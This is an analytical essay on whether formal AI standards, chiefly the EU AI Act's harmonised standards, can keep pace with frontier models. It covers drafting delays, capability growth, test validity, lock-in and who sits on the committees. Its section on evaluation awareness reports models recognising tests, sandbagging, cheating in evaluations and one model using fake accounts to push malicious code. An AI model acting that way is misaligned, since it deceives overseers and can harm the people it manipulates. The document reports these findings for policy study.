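# Whether formal standards can keep pace with frontier AI development

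## How a formal standard is made, and how far AI moves meanwhile

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to make, test or manage something, such as a shipping container or a company's risks. When governments regulate technology, they often set a broad duty in law and rely on standards for the detail, as the European Union did in its AI Act of 2024. Committees take several years to agree on a standard, while frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, changes within months.

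Critics give four reasons to doubt that formal standards can keep up with frontier AI: the procedure is slow, the testing of AI models is still immature, a standard written too early can lock in weak practice, and large companies dominate the committees. Slowness is the most familiar complaint. To judge it, readers need to know something about what the committees produce and how a text gains legal force.

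### Formal standards and the bodies that write them

Under the usual definition, from Guide 2 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standard is a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for activities or their results", for common and repeated use. The people who write it must reach consensus, and a recognised body must approve it. Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest. It need not be unanimous, but a committee has to work through a serious objection and cannot simply outvote it.

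The recognised standards bodies are ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union at world level, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in Europe. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, note that some scholars define standards more widely to include rules from business consortia and open-source communities. Limiting the term to the recognised bodies is more useful for studying speed, because a consortium can publish a document without going through the formal consensus procedure.

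Standards also differ in how specific they are. A process standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, sets out what an organisation must do, such as assess risks or keep records. A technical specification sets a detailed requirement or test method, such as a named benchmark with a pass mark. (ISO also uses "Technical Specification" for a type of publication on subjects where experts have not yet reached consensus.) For older products, a single document can do both jobs. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of the shipping container, which a manufacturer can build and test once a standard states its dimensions and performance requirements. They argue that advanced AI needs a further layer below the standard, such as the safety benchmarks of the engineering consortium MLCommons, which a company could use within a testing process that the standard describes.

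### The route from request to legal effect

In the EU, a standard that supports a law starts when the European Commission sends the standards bodies a request naming the legal requirements to cover. The bodies may refuse. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards for the AI Act. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but do not draft.

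A finished draft goes to public enquiry, which national standards bodies run and where any interested party may comment, according to a presentation in the files of the Council of the EU. A formal vote normally follows. If the outcome of the enquiry is positive, the vote can be skipped, and under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) the comments are then held for the next version of the text.

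A text published by CEN and CENELEC gains legal effect only after the Commission has found that it satisfies the law and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. To allow this assessment, every harmonised standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law) must include an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists what the standard does not cover.

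Once a standard is cited, a provider who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the provider meets the legal duties the standard covers. Authorities who disagree bear the burden of proof. The standard remains voluntary, but a provider who shows compliance another way must build the case alone, at greater cost.

### The argument from speed

With the procedure in view, the complaint about slowness can take the form of an explicit argument:

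1. Formal standards take years to write.
2. Frontier models change substantially within months.
3. A useful standard has to describe current practice.
4. Therefore a formal standard for frontier AI is out of date when it arrives.

The claims about pace are fairly easy to document, but the conclusion depends just as much on the claim about current practice, which is harder to defend.

### How long standards take

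ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to a study by Roberts and Ziosi based on 50 semi-structured interviews. To get a wide range of views, they interviewed people who write standards in the traditional bodies, people in competing institutions such as consortia, and people in governments and companies who use the standards. This range matters because people who write standards have an interest in their institution writing more of them. The study's case is standards against harmful bias in large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

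Several of the findings explain why standards take so long. Bias in older systems that classify things, such as job applications, is well researched and has known remedies. But language models produce free text and serve many purposes, and experts have not settled what a fair result would be, so a committee that works by consensus has little to agree on. Work also slowed because some members could not attend consistently and newcomers reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed. One interviewee estimated that a new participant needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is longer than ISO's shortest track. Faster procedures exist, but Roberts and Ziosi judge them still slow compared with AI development.

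The study is evidence of how insiders explain the delay, and it does not present its case as representative of all AI standards. The choice of fairness could bias the result in either direction. Fairness is a relatively mature topic in AI governance, so standards on newer subjects could take longer. But it is also a moral and political dispute in a way that cybersecurity, for example, is not, which could make work on a fairness standard unusually slow.

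The European Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024 and missed the deadline. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the old request with one fitted to the final text of the Act. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks away, and the two bodies missed that as well. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

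One standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole route. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. The standard sets requirements for a quality management system, the internal arrangements a provider of AI systems uses to control and document its work. The draft entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki. The regulatory database Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

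That is almost 41 months from the request of May 2023, longer than ISO's slowest track. About 29 of those months passed before the enquiry opened. Enquiry to adoption took another eight and a half, and the Commission's assessment and citation took three. Most of the delay therefore came while experts were still trying to produce a draft, so shortening only the voting would have saved little.

The other standards are further behind. EN 18286 was still the only one cited on 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament's research service last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The rest were in development. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the texts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity among them. JTC 21 has published a few other documents, including competence requirements for AI ethicists, but these carry no presumption of conformity.

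The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. For systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and law enforcement, the duties were delayed by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, they were delayed by 12 months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Parliament's research service reports that the amendment gives the late standards as one of the reasons for the delay.

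In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes JTC 21 as the largest and most inclusive committee structure anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. In a 2025 post, Smith attributes the delay in the standards partly to this breadth and to the complexity of the task. Smith also attributes it to the EU's request for standards in areas where no state of the art exists. A quicker procedure would not solve that problem. Smith adds that late standards are common in Europe. The revision of the main cement standard has taken more than a decade.

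The claim that formal standards take years is well supported, but the 2025 European request covers only high-risk AI systems, which are applications that could do significant harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It deals with the requirements for these systems in Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, which run from risk management and data quality to conformity assessment. Frontier models fall under a separate chapter on general-purpose AI. Following standards for those models would also give a presumption of conformity under the Act, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, and it refers providers to a voluntary code of practice. The record of JTC 21 therefore shows how long the procedure can take on a new subject in AI, but gives only indirect evidence about standards for frontier models. If the Commission requested those in December 2026 and the work took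 as long as EN 18286 did, the first citation would come in the spring of 2030.

### How far models move in that time

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the pace of change by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

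If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d*. Applying this formula to the three ISO tracks gives the figures below, assuming the trend holds. For comparison, the last column uses an older, slower trend, the doubling time of about seven months that METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025.

| Time to write the standard | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in time horizon | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
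|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 5 | 32-fold | about 6-fold |
| 24 months | 6.7 | about 100-fold | about 11-fold |
| 36 months | 10 | about 1,000-fold | about 35-fold |

Suppose a committee starts work when the best models can complete tasks that take a person one hour. On the 18-month track, the best models would be able to complete 32-hour tasks, most of a working week, by the time the committee published its standard. On the 36-month track, they would be able to complete tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

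The longer projection is somewhat doubtful because the doubling time has roughly halved from the older trend to the newer one. There is no strong reason to expect it to stay the same for another three years, and it could move in either direction. The figure looks more reliable over shorter periods. METR (2026) put the growth at about sixfold in the nine months after its original paper, or a doubling every three and a half months. It also warns that many readers overstate the precision of these measurements, which have historically had error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. But an error of a factor of two is a single doubling, less than four months of progress at the current rate, which barely affects the comparison with a procedure that takes years.

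This growth does not necessarily make a standard obsolete. Standards do not specify task length, and a clause that requires a provider to log a system's operation applies equally whether the system can do one hour of work or 32. Growth in capability matters only where a standard's text depends on what models can do. For example, a test may become too easy to tell models apart, or a rule on human oversight may assume that a person can check each output in a reasonable time.

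METR's tests show how quickly such dependent parts can change. METR released its original time-horizon data in March 2025. By January 2026 it had moved to a revised version, with new estimates for recent models, and by November it was also using new, harder tasks. A formal standard that named the original test suite in March 2025 and followed ISO's shortest track would have come out in September 2026 with a suite METR had already revised. The claim about the pace of models is therefore strong for technical specifications.

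### Whether a standard has to describe current practice

The natural reply to the argument that standards are too slow is that a good standard need not follow the frontier, and the Commission takes this view. In its request, the Commission tells the committee to reflect the state of the art, which it defines as what practitioners accept as good practice on the basis of consolidated findings. This need not include the latest research if it is still experimental. A harmonised standard is meant to trail the newest work, so lagging behind it is not a defect.

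Roberts and Ziosi make a similar distinction. They think the traditional bodies should leave "leading-edge" technical questions to others and write process and management standards for "trailing-edge" ones, where good practice has had time to settle. Such standards age slowly; the request, for example, describes risk management as a continuous process throughout a system's life, which doesn't depend on which model is newest. For accuracy, it has providers select, declare and measure suitable metrics, so they can change a metric without anyone changing the standard. Some of the interviewees made a similar point about certificates, saying that one for a language model may soon lose its value because the model keeps changing, and that certifying the organisation may work better.

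Even standards that age slowly need updating. ISO/IEC 22989, which defines basic AI terms, dates from 2022 and is already under revision to add vocabulary for advanced AI. The more technical ISO/IEC TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias, was nearly out of date when it appeared in 2024. ChatGPT had brought language models into mass use more than a year earlier, yet the document does not deal specifically with bias in those models, and Roberts and Ziosi doubt how far it applies to them. Two documents are a small sample, but they fit the expectation that more technical standards date sooner.

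Limiting a standard to process makes compliance harder to assess. Suppose a standard requires the developer of a frontier model to choose suitable tests for dangerous capabilities, run them and record the results. An auditor can confirm that the tests were run and recorded, but can't tell from the standard whether they were good tests or whether the scores should have stopped a release. A careful developer and a careless one could both pass. To distinguish them, the standard would have to name tests and thresholds, which are the parts that go out of date fastest.

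The Commission's request contains the same tension, since it allows freedom in selecting metrics but also calls for "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance" where applicable. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that the traditional bodies can deliver this for advanced AI. They think formal standards will lack the detail needed to guide testing of the newest models, because the procedures are slow and the technology changes quickly.

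A standards body can therefore revise a detailed text often, or write an abstract one that lasts. Frequent revision is hard under the present European rules, because a new edition has to go through enquiry, assessment and citation again before it carries the presumption of conformity. For EN 18286, those stages took eleven and a half months after the draft was finished. At METR's current rate, AI time horizons would double about three times in that period, a roughly ninefold increase, and writing the revision would take additional time.

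In Europe, a standard written in general terms can make the law harder to enforce, even if it seems easier to write. Once the Commission has cited a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, however general the wording. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard it finds too general. If it does cite one, an authority that suspects a provider of weak testing has to prove the failure itself, without a test in the standard to measure the provider against.

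## Whether AI evaluation is mature enough to standardise, and the risk of fixing weak practice

An authority could hold a careless provider to account more easily if a standard named a test and a pass mark. But for many properties of frontier models, nobody yet has a test good enough to include, and critics add that a poor test would be hard to replace once it was part of a standard.

### What a standard needs from a test

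A test in a standard must be reproducible, meaning that independent laboratories get consistent results, and valid, meaning that the result predicts how the product behaves in use. Without reproducibility, a provider could choose the laboratory most likely to pass its product. Bicycle helmet tests meet both requirements reasonably well. Any competent laboratory can drop a helmet onto an anvil and measure the shock, and the helmet will absorb a similar blow on the road in much the same way.

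In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described the checklist it uses to assess harmonised standards. Tests should be reproducible and should demonstrate compliance in a way others can verify. Requirements should apply to the product itself, not to the competence or resources of the company behind it. A committee therefore can't always avoid the difficulty of testing by writing a process standard, although some duties in the AI Act, such as the quality management system in Article 17, concern the organisation.

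In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain why AI systems make both conditions hard to meet. The two researchers, at Sapienza University of Rome, favour AI standards, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

The most basic problem is random variation, because a model can give different outputs to the same input. A laboratory can suppress this variation by fixing the hardware, the software and the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices). But users don't run the model under those conditions, so making a test easier to reproduce can make it less valid.

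Results also depend on training data that the provider may not control. Providers often use data that others collected and documented incompletely, so it can be hard to tell whether the data includes the test questions or close copies of them.

Benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, are fragile too. A small change in the questions can lower the score sharply, which suggests that some models have learnt surface patterns. Whether a language model behaves harmfully can depend on the exact prompt and on the tools it can use. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want to replace the single score with families of tests, including attempts by human testers to provoke failures. But the more a test relies on the tester's ingenuity, the less likely two laboratories are to get the same result.

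Model updates soon make a certificate out of date, yet a full evaluation after each one could cost too much. A standard would have to state in advance which changes require a new test.

### A looser definition of reproducibility

Bisconti and Galisai propose that a result should count as reproduced if a second laboratory finds that the measured property stays within declared limits, instead of requiring the same outputs. The laboratory first fixes seeds and software versions to get a baseline, then varies the conditions in a controlled way to imitate real use and records how much the score changes. The provider supplies the test environment so that outsiders can rerun everything.

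For example, suppose a provider declares that its model refuses 96% of a set of 1,000 harmful requests, give or take two percentage points. Laboratory A gets 95.4%, and Laboratory B, on different hardware, gets 96.9%. Hardly any of the model's answers match word for word, but both scores fall between 94% and 98%, so the result counts as reproduced. Laboratory B then rewords the requests without changing their meaning, and the refusal rate drops to 88%. The claim does not hold for the reworded requests, so the provider has to fix the model or narrow the claim.

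Suppose the standard sets a pass mark of 95%. If the requests are independent, an observed rate of 96% on 1,000 of them has a standard error of √(0.96 × 0.04 / 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. A range of two standard errors on each side runs from roughly 94.8% to 97.2%, so the true rate could be below the mark. With 4,000 requests the range narrows to about 95.4% to 96.6%, so the true rate is probably above the mark. A standard with a pass mark therefore has to set the number of requests and state whether the score or the lower end of its range must reach the mark. It would also need to cap the declared limits, or a provider could declare very generous ones.

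This scheme looks workable for random variation. It helps less with validity, because a stable score can still poorly predict behaviour outside the test.

It also does not set a pass mark. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set sensible thresholds for every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would leave thresholds to separate profiles for each sector. That suits high-risk systems, which have an intended purpose, but it is awkward for a frontier model, which people use for moderation, medicine and many other purposes.

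### Tests that models outgrow

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, reached this point 14 months after its launch, which is less time than the shortest ISO drafting track takes. The best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

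A committee could have used a test like FrontierMath to decide which models need extra safeguards, even though FrontierMath is not a safety test. Suppose a committee had started work in July 2025 on a standard with a threshold of 50% on Tier 4. On the 18-month track, the standard would appear in January 2027, with the best models far above the threshold. It would still require safeguards for those models, but the committee would need a new test to separate them from more capable successors.

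Such tests may also be losing their usefulness faster than they used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its general capability index began growing about 90% faster in April 2024.

Saturation does less harm where the pass mark represents an adequate level of safety. Nearly all new cars pass their brake tests, for example, but that doesn't mean the tests have failed. A near-perfect score is harder to interpret for an AI model, because the model may have achieved it in a way the testers did not intend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has caught models trying to cheat in its evaluations.

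### Models that recognise a test

Unlike bicycle helmets, frontier models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that this can distort results because a model may underperform on tests of dangerous skills or present itself as safer and more cooperative than it is.

Awareness of being evaluated is now very common, at least in some tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents evidence from pre-release model tests. In 96% of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

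Anthropic's own audits bear more directly on whether models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than just consider it. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, goes through these audits. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge model then scored each transcript. The scores linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post fairly complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

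*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being evaluated, and less when researchers added it. If this holds generally, safety scores make models look safer than they are.

Even expert evaluators disagree about how to interpret test results. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A certification laboratory following a written procedure is unlikely to settle a question that Anthropic and AISI could not.

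Testing is still useful when a model suspects it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thinks the situation is simulated. A pass is weaker evidence, because it may only show that the model knew what the testers wanted. This is awkward for a harmonised standard, because developers gain the presumption of conformity by passing. A committee could reasonably write a clause under which a failed test blocks a release, but it would be much harder to justify one under which a passed test is enough to show safety.

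### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that avoids some of these problems. It tests how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, before the model has learnt to act as an assistant. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each fragment of text that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better for both. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki says he wants the measure to "inform shared safety standards". Developers would agree on limits and not cross one until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough.

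The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5's loss and about 0.76 for the loss at which models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which is like guessing among 2.1 equally likely fragments of text instead of 2.7.

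In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to it as the basis for a limit. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists models whose loss and capability come apart on Anthropic's internal index:

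| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that barred any model with a loss below 0.89 (an invented threshold) would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan adds that developers could alter a model's loss by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. A limit might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

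Results are also hard to reproduce, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the levels. A standard could specify a common text, but a published text may end up in training data, and a secret one fits badly in a formal standard, which anyone should be able to consult.

Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but independent evidence suggests the same thing. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch's capability index rose about half as fast as the best scores among all such models (52%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a limit written into a standard would loosen every year even if its wording stayed the same.

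The AI Act uses training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, to identify the most capable general-purpose models, and this measure is already becoming outdated. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of this compute when legislators drafted the Act, and was a reasonable proxy for capability. Within a few years, the proxy has started to break down as developers gain more from later stages of training and from synthetic data.

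### How a weak test could become locked in

The lock-in argument is that a formal standard would keep a test in use after it had gone out of date, because of the standard's legal effect. According to the Commission, companies seek legal certainty from the presumption of conformity. A provider could also run a newer and better test, but it would gain no extra legal protection by doing so. Following the standard therefore becomes the safe course, and a company with a limited budget may do nothing more.

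Companies and auditors then build test environments, train staff and issue certificates around one method, so each of them loses something if that method changes. This is plausible, but there is little evidence of it in AI so far because assessment under the Act has hardly begun.

Revising a standard takes about as long as drafting one, and the companies that have paid for the old method sit on the committee, where they can delay a change with sustained objections. Revision matters more when CEN and CENELEC defer enquiry comments to the next edition, because they may then publish a standard with weaknesses that everyone on the committee already knows about.

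If all this holds, a weak test stays in force after experts have stopped trusting it. The argument is strongest for a technical specification that names a test and sets a pass mark, and much weaker for a clause that requires a provider to choose and justify its own metrics.

The bias standards, written mostly for systems that classify things, offer a partial check. The US four-fifths rule, which suits such systems, compares selection rates. If a hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 0.7, below the rule's threshold of 0.8, which points to possible discrimination. A chatbot that drafts reference letters may describe women in weaker terms, but it selects nobody, so there is no ratio to calculate. The 2021 technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, does not deal directly with fairness. A company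 could apply such documents to a language model in good faith and still miss most of its bias.

This shows that a test no longer fits, but it doesn't show lock-in. The bias documents don't give a presumption of conformity by themselves, and interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that few organisations adopt international AI standards, so companies can ignore the outdated parts with few consequences. Lock-in would become a risk if Europe adopted such a text and cited it, and CEN and CENELEC do plan to adopt some international standards directly.

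The history of ISO/IEC 42001 is more encouraging. The Commission examined this management standard for the quality management duty in Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, although citing it would have been easy. The standard had been ready since 2023, companies including Anthropic had begun to use it, and the European drafts were late. The Commission rejected it because its concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation can read as uncertainty about its own goals, whereas the Act means the probability and severity of harm.

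So an existing standard with paying users did not automatically gain legal effect, though the Commission's refusal meant that providers had to wait for EN 18286. This is only one case, and it concerned a mismatch of purpose rather than an outdated test. The Commission also acted before citation, when refusing is easiest. No one yet knows how it would treat a cited AI standard that had become outdated.

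### Replies to the lock-in argument

The Commission can act after it has cited a standard. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard that does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. This needs no new text from the committee, so a weak test need not stay in force until experts agree on a better one. A restriction might remove the legal effect of a single outdated clause. But somebody has to notice the problem and be willing to object, and the Commission may well hesitate to withdraw a citation because companies would have no standard to follow while they wait for a replacement.

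Defenders of standards can also argue that drafting exposes disagreements before they do any harm. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts for the AI Act. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. According to the Commission, the review showed the committee's experts where gaps remained. It took place 17 months before CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the standards, so none of the faults had legal effect. This is a good reason to start drafting standards early, but it doesn't justify citing them early.

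*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Two peer-reviewed studies reached opposite conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Shared rules on method might have exposed this sooner. Lan and colleagues want such rules, but open to revision at any time, so that the field does not lock in its assumptions too early.

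Bisconti and Galisai give what seems the strongest reason to accept an imperfect standard. Without one, they argue, every provider has to invent its own proof that its system is good enough, and every assessor has to judge evidence that it cannot compare with anyone else's. Frontier developers' voluntary safety policies were in roughly that state in early 2025. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, found them so different that outsiders struggled to compare them. OpenAI's policy, for instance, depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons such as biological ones, and reasonable observers could disagree about what that meant. A company can change its own tests much faster than a committee can, whether it is replacing a weak test or dropping a strict one.

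Pistillo addresses the objection that experts understand AI capabilities too poorly to standardise their measurement by proposing to start with what they already agree on, such as some of the component skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Industry groups would settle a first version before the standards bodies take it over. AISI favours a similar order. It describes its techniques for testing whether models would sabotage research as still in development, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it plans to help establish best practice that could inform formal standards later. On present evidence, developing best practice before formal standards looks right for pass marks. Rules for reporting a test, such as the number of runs, the spread of the scores and any signs that the model recognised the test, depend much less on which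 test turns out to be best, so a committee could start on those now.

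## Who writes the standards: industry influence and the civil society critique

Many critics of AI standards object to the committees that write them as much as to the standards themselves. One complaint, about balance, is that companies outnumber and outspend everyone else on these committees. More seats and money for other groups could correct this. The other complaint, about legitimacy, is that a standards body should not settle questions of fundamental rights, such as how much discrimination to tolerate, however balanced its committees are.

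### Whether standards bodies should settle questions of rights

Christine Galvagna set out the complaint about legitimacy in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI. The AI Act was still a proposal, which Galvagna read alongside the EU's existing rules on standards. Galvagna also interviewed experts, mainly members of JTC 21's working groups, and civil society organisations contributed through interviews, workshops and polls.

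The interview evidence is limited. The names of JTC 21's members are generally not public, so Galvagna had trouble finding people to interview, and few participants in the civil society workshop knew enough about standards to contribute with confidence. The Institute calls the research inconclusive. But the main argument depends on the text of the law, so the small sample weakens it little.

In EU product law, lawmakers are supposed to make the political choices and leave only technical ones to standards bodies. The directive on recreational boats, for example, sets maximum noise levels in decibels, and engineers work out how to meet them. Under the Commission's own guidance, choices such as the maximum permissible exposure to a hazard must stay with lawmakers. The AI Act sets no such limits. It requires accuracy to be "appropriate" and the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions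 to be "acceptable", without defining either word.

Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to flag claims for fraud investigation. At one setting the system catches 80 of every 100 fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 500 honest claimants. At a stricter setting it catches 60 and wrongly flags 150. An engineer can measure all four numbers, but no engineering method can determine whether catching 20 more fraudulent claims is worth wrongly flagging 350 more honest claimants.

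Galvagna considered where else a provider might learn what risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. The state of the art is little help, because there is no agreed measure of such risk and courts weigh competing rights case by case. International standards committees have the same shortage of legal expertise. The Commission could issue guidance, but in 2023 it had published no detailed plans for any. Galvagna concludes that there is a "regulatory gap" in which each company decides for itself, because neither the law nor the standards define acceptable risk.

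Galvagna's paper recommends three changes to bring more of civil society into standardisation. EU law already guarantees a role, and offers funding, to organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, known as Annex III organisations. The paper recommends widening those categories and raising the funding. It also recommends that the EU pay for more individual experts from civil society through its StandICT grants, and create or fund a central hub to support their work.

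Galvagna doubts that participation alone would supply the missing political and legal guidance. The paper therefore also suggests that the Commission write common specifications (its own technical rules) on safety and rights issues the standards fail to cover. A proposed AI benchmarking institute could address questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly.

Later events partly support this analysis. The checklist that the European Commission uses to assess harmonised standards warns committees against interpreting legal requirements. A committee that follows this advice can't say what "acceptable" means, which is what providers most need to know. The Commission no longer has private consultants check whether a standard satisfies the law, a practice that worried Galvagna. Its own officials now assess the AI standards, but the expertise it lists for them is in AI and standardisation, not in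 human rights law.

Defenders of the system can reply that safety standards have always involved value judgements, and that lawmakers are no faster than committees. Galvagna's paper notes that the EU turned to standards because its legislative process was too slow for industry when laws contained the technical detail. That slowness is a serious problem, but mainly for test methods. A limit on tolerable harm doesn't need to change with every new model, so lawmakers could set it and leave the measurement to a committee.

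The complaint about legitimacy therefore seems strong for thresholds and weak for measurement and record-keeping. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes a similar distinction. It asks the EU to name areas where standards may not support legislation, such as the definition of fundamental rights. Standards for frontier models would raise a similar problem, because somebody would have to decide what chance of catastrophic misuse is acceptable.

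### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so outsiders have had to estimate the balance of interests. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other websites for *Bias baked in* (January 2025) and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

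In February 2026 the European Commission gave a very different picture, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. A representative of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs the task group, so the survey was not industry-led. But the Commission gave no breakdown or response rate, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. About a year earlier, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

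The two counts can differ without either being wrong. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 committee members, 78 of them from companies and consultancies, but the Commission put the committee at more than 200 experts at the time, which would make those 78 less than 40% of the total. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect bias in who advertises their membership online, but consultants who sell advice on AI standards have an obvious motive to advertise theirs. The questionnaire could be biased in the other direction, since people who care about inclusiveness are probably more willing to fill in a survey about it.

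How people are categorized may matter even more. The Observatory's 143 include 29 people who fit none of the groups above. Adding them all to academia and civil society gives 65 people, or 45%. If seven of the 24 consultants described themselves as independents, the total would rise to 72, a majority. A self-employed consultant could honestly choose that category on the questionnaire, even though the Observatory counts consultants on the corporate side.

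Both counts also give every member equal weight, which is misleading because members do very different amounts of work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Ten volunteers who each give two hours a week put in half the time of one company employee who works on standards full-time. Without records of attendance or drafting, neither survey can show who has the most influence.

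The evidence on the national committees is firmer, because some standards bodies publish their members' names. These committees also have more formal power, because they set the positions of the national delegations that vote on the drafts, while Annex III organisations have no vote. Corporate Europe Observatory's counts are as follows.

| National AI committee | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
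|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | more than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | more than half | about 20% | 2 of 89 members |
| Netherlands | 30 of 52 members | no figure | fewer organisations than Philips has branches listed |

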